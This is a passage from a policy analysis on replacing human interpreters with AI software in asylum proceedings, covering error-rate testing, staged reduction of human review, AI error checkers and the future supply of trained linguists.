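These figures assume independent errors, but errors tend to cluster in particular interviews. A standard correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of utterances from each speaker and ρ measures how strongly errors are correlated within a speaker's utterances. If ρ were 0.01, a value invented for illustration, testing full interviews of 600 utterances would raise the required sample from 3,000 utterances to about 21,000. Taking 100 utterances from each speaker would raise it only to about 6,000, from 60 people. The agency should therefore test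 many speakers briefly rather than a few at length.

Money wouldn't be the main obstacle to testing in Spanish. In *Beyond Prompts*, an expert's check cost about $4.89 per passage, so checking 3,000 passages would cost roughly $15,000. Experts who count only critical errors would work faster, though listening to recordings takes longer than reading. For Moba or Ixil, the difficulty would be finding 60 willing speakers and two independent experts in a language with hardly any interpreters. If the agency can't test a language, it has no grounds for reducing oversight in it.

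### What standard is fair?

The rate of 1 in 1,000 is only an example, and nobody knows whether human interpreters achieve it in asylum interviews. The fairest minimum standard is the performance of the average qualified interpreter in the same interviews under the same conditions. Requiring perfection would be unfair because no interpreter could achieve it. Comparing the software with a relative who interprets for the claimant would set the standard too low wherever the agency could hire a professional.

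There is a case for holding software to a higher standard than human interpreters and translators, because a widely used model may repeat one mistake in hundreds of cases and its fluent distortions are hard to notice. But software doesn't get tired, and an agency can correct a repeated mistake everywhere at once. On balance, the agency should require software to be at least as accurate overall as people, and set a separate limit on distortions such as reversed negations.

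Proving that software is more accurate than interpreters takes a larger sample than one might expect. Suppose that in 3,000 utterances the interpreters make 12 critical errors and the software makes six. If both were equally accurate, the software would still do at least that well about 12% of the time by chance. If the same two-to-one ratio held over 9,000 utterances, with 36 errors against 18, that probability would be about 1%.

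If a claimant cannot get a qualified interpreter, software that is better than her actual alternative might justify holding a provisional hearing, but not ending the search for an interpreter.

### How linguists' jobs could change

The agency could reduce human checking in stages, separately for each language.

| Stage | The linguist's job | Evidence that would justify it | What should reverse it |
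|---|---|---|---|
| Software interprets under supervision | Live monitor | Software and monitor together let through no more critical errors than an interpreter working alone | Monitors miss planted errors, or interrupt so often that interviews break down |
| A linguist checks each recording before the decision | Reviewer | Few errors affect later questions, and reviewers catch nearly all critical ones | Officers often have to repeat interviews |
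| Linguists check a sample | Auditor | Software alone does at least as well as qualified interpreters in real interviews | The audit finds too many errors, the supplier changes the model, or speakers of an untested dialect arrive |

Translated documents could go through similar stages sooner, starting with printed birth certificates in Spanish.

Auditors can notice a serious decline from a fairly small sample. If an update raised the critical error rate to 1 in 100 utterances, a check of 300 utterances would have a 95% chance of containing at least one critical error. At the approved rate of 1 in 1,000, the same check would still have a 26% chance of containing one, so a single error should lead to a larger check, and several should bring interpreters back. Claimants whose interviews aren't checked would still need a recording in both languages and the right to ask for a human.

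People would still have to do two other jobs at every stage. The first is examining systems before an agency buys them, and this work already exists. In the CIOL publication, linguists at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, describe assessing the accuracy of language tools, setting requirements for new ones and shaping policy on their use. The second is advising clients on which tool suits a task and when to use a person instead, which NAATI sees as the role of practitioners as "risk managers".

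When a translation is disputed, courts would also need an expert to retranslate the contested passage and explain whether the difference could have changed the outcome. This expert shouldn't be someone who approved the system, because she would be judging her own work.

### Could a second AI do the checking?

Automatic error detection has improved quickly. Google Translate's researchers built a detector that performed about as well as XCOMET, an established program (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025, *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*). In the *Beyond Prompts* test, the largest version of XCOMET found 34% of the severe errors in the English–Russian translations.

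A system called ORBIT found 82% in the same test, compared with 65% for a human expert. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each write an error report, and Claude then merges the three. ORBIT's severe ratings were at least as reliable as the human expert's, since 71% of them matched severe errors marked by the experts, compared with 65% for the human. GPT-5.4 alone found 75%. Merging three reports from one model found 79%, so using different models helped a little.

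At the prices Popov and colleagues paid, checking 600 passages would cost about $103 with three models and about $5 with GPT-5.4 alone. At these prices, a rule that only people may check translations is hard to defend. The software is probably best used today as the second check on a written document. If a translator catches 65% of the severe errors and ORBIT catches 82% of the rest, together they catch about 94%, compared with 88% for two translators. The real figure would be lower if the software tends to miss the same errors as the translator.

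ORBIT also performed fairly well in other major languages. It found 62% of major errors in English–German translations, while a second human annotator found 49%. But the researchers didn't test low-resource languages. They also warn that suppliers may change the underlying models without notice, so an agency would have to retest the checker as well as the translator.

A test can also greatly overstate how well a checker finds errors. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026) tested whether AI models could tell if English–German translations contained a critical error. On a test set made partly of artificial errors, a committee of three GPT-4o runs scored 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. On an older set with subtler changes of meaning, it scored 0.42. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o, but the gap suggests that good results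 on artificial errors alone are not enough to approve a checker.

Quality checking is further behind for speech than for text, since a checker that works only from the transcript can't catch speech recognition errors. Some automatic quality measures take the audio as input, but *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026) found that they still fail to use it to check the speaker's gender or tone of voice. The researchers knew of only one collection of speech translations with human scores for testing such measures, and it consists of conference talks.

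A second AI could choose which interview passages a linguist should hear first. The linguist should also listen to a random sample of the passages it didn't flag, to find out what the AI misses. If those samples consistently contained no more critical errors than a human reviewer misses, the agency could let the AI do more of the checking.

### Will there be enough linguists left?

All of these jobs need people who can interpret well, which takes practice. Beginners usually get that practice from simple appointments and routine letters, the kind of work that software takes over first. A court in 2040 could therefore need ten Spanish-language auditors and find few people with enough experience to do the job.

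Some evidence suggests that this has started. ITI (2026), the British translators' and interpreters' institute, reports an estimate by the Oxford economist Carl Frey that the United States would have had about 28,000 more translation jobs between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation. Frey doesn't regard this as mass displacement. His estimate counts jobs that were never created, and it covers translation in general, so it can't show how many legal interpreters the courts will have. It also covers only the years before the strongest current models. CIUTI (2025), which represents university translation and interpreting schools, asks whether there is still the will to train people or whether everyone thinks technology has solved the problem.

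Professional bodies differ in how optimistic they are about the profession. The International Federation of Translators fears deskilling and a marked fall in the number of active professionals. CIOL expects the volume of translated text to grow, with the most skilled linguists most in demand. ATA (2025), the American association, says growing use of AI highlights the need for experts. Ludmila Stern, who founded an interpreting degree in Sydney, told Medianet that she doesn't believe the profession will disappear. All of them have an interest in people continuing to enter the profession. Even if CIOL is right about demand, high pay for experts doesn't help graduates who can't get their first hundred hours of work.

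The danger in reducing oversight is that the reduction becomes impossible to reverse. A smaller profession isn't a problem in itself, because an agency will need fewer linguists if sampling replaces full review. But the federation cites a global IT outage in 2024 as a reason not to replace skilled people entirely. A bad model update could similarly disrupt interviews, and an agency that had let its interpreters go couldn't replace them within a week.

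An agency can guard against this by assigning, say, one interview in ten to human interpreters at random, even after the software has passed. Trainees could sit in on these interviews and take over the simpler parts under supervision. The interviews would also provide new human results to compare with the software's. Using human interpreters would reduce the savings expected from the software, so the agency should include their cost when it decides whether to buy.
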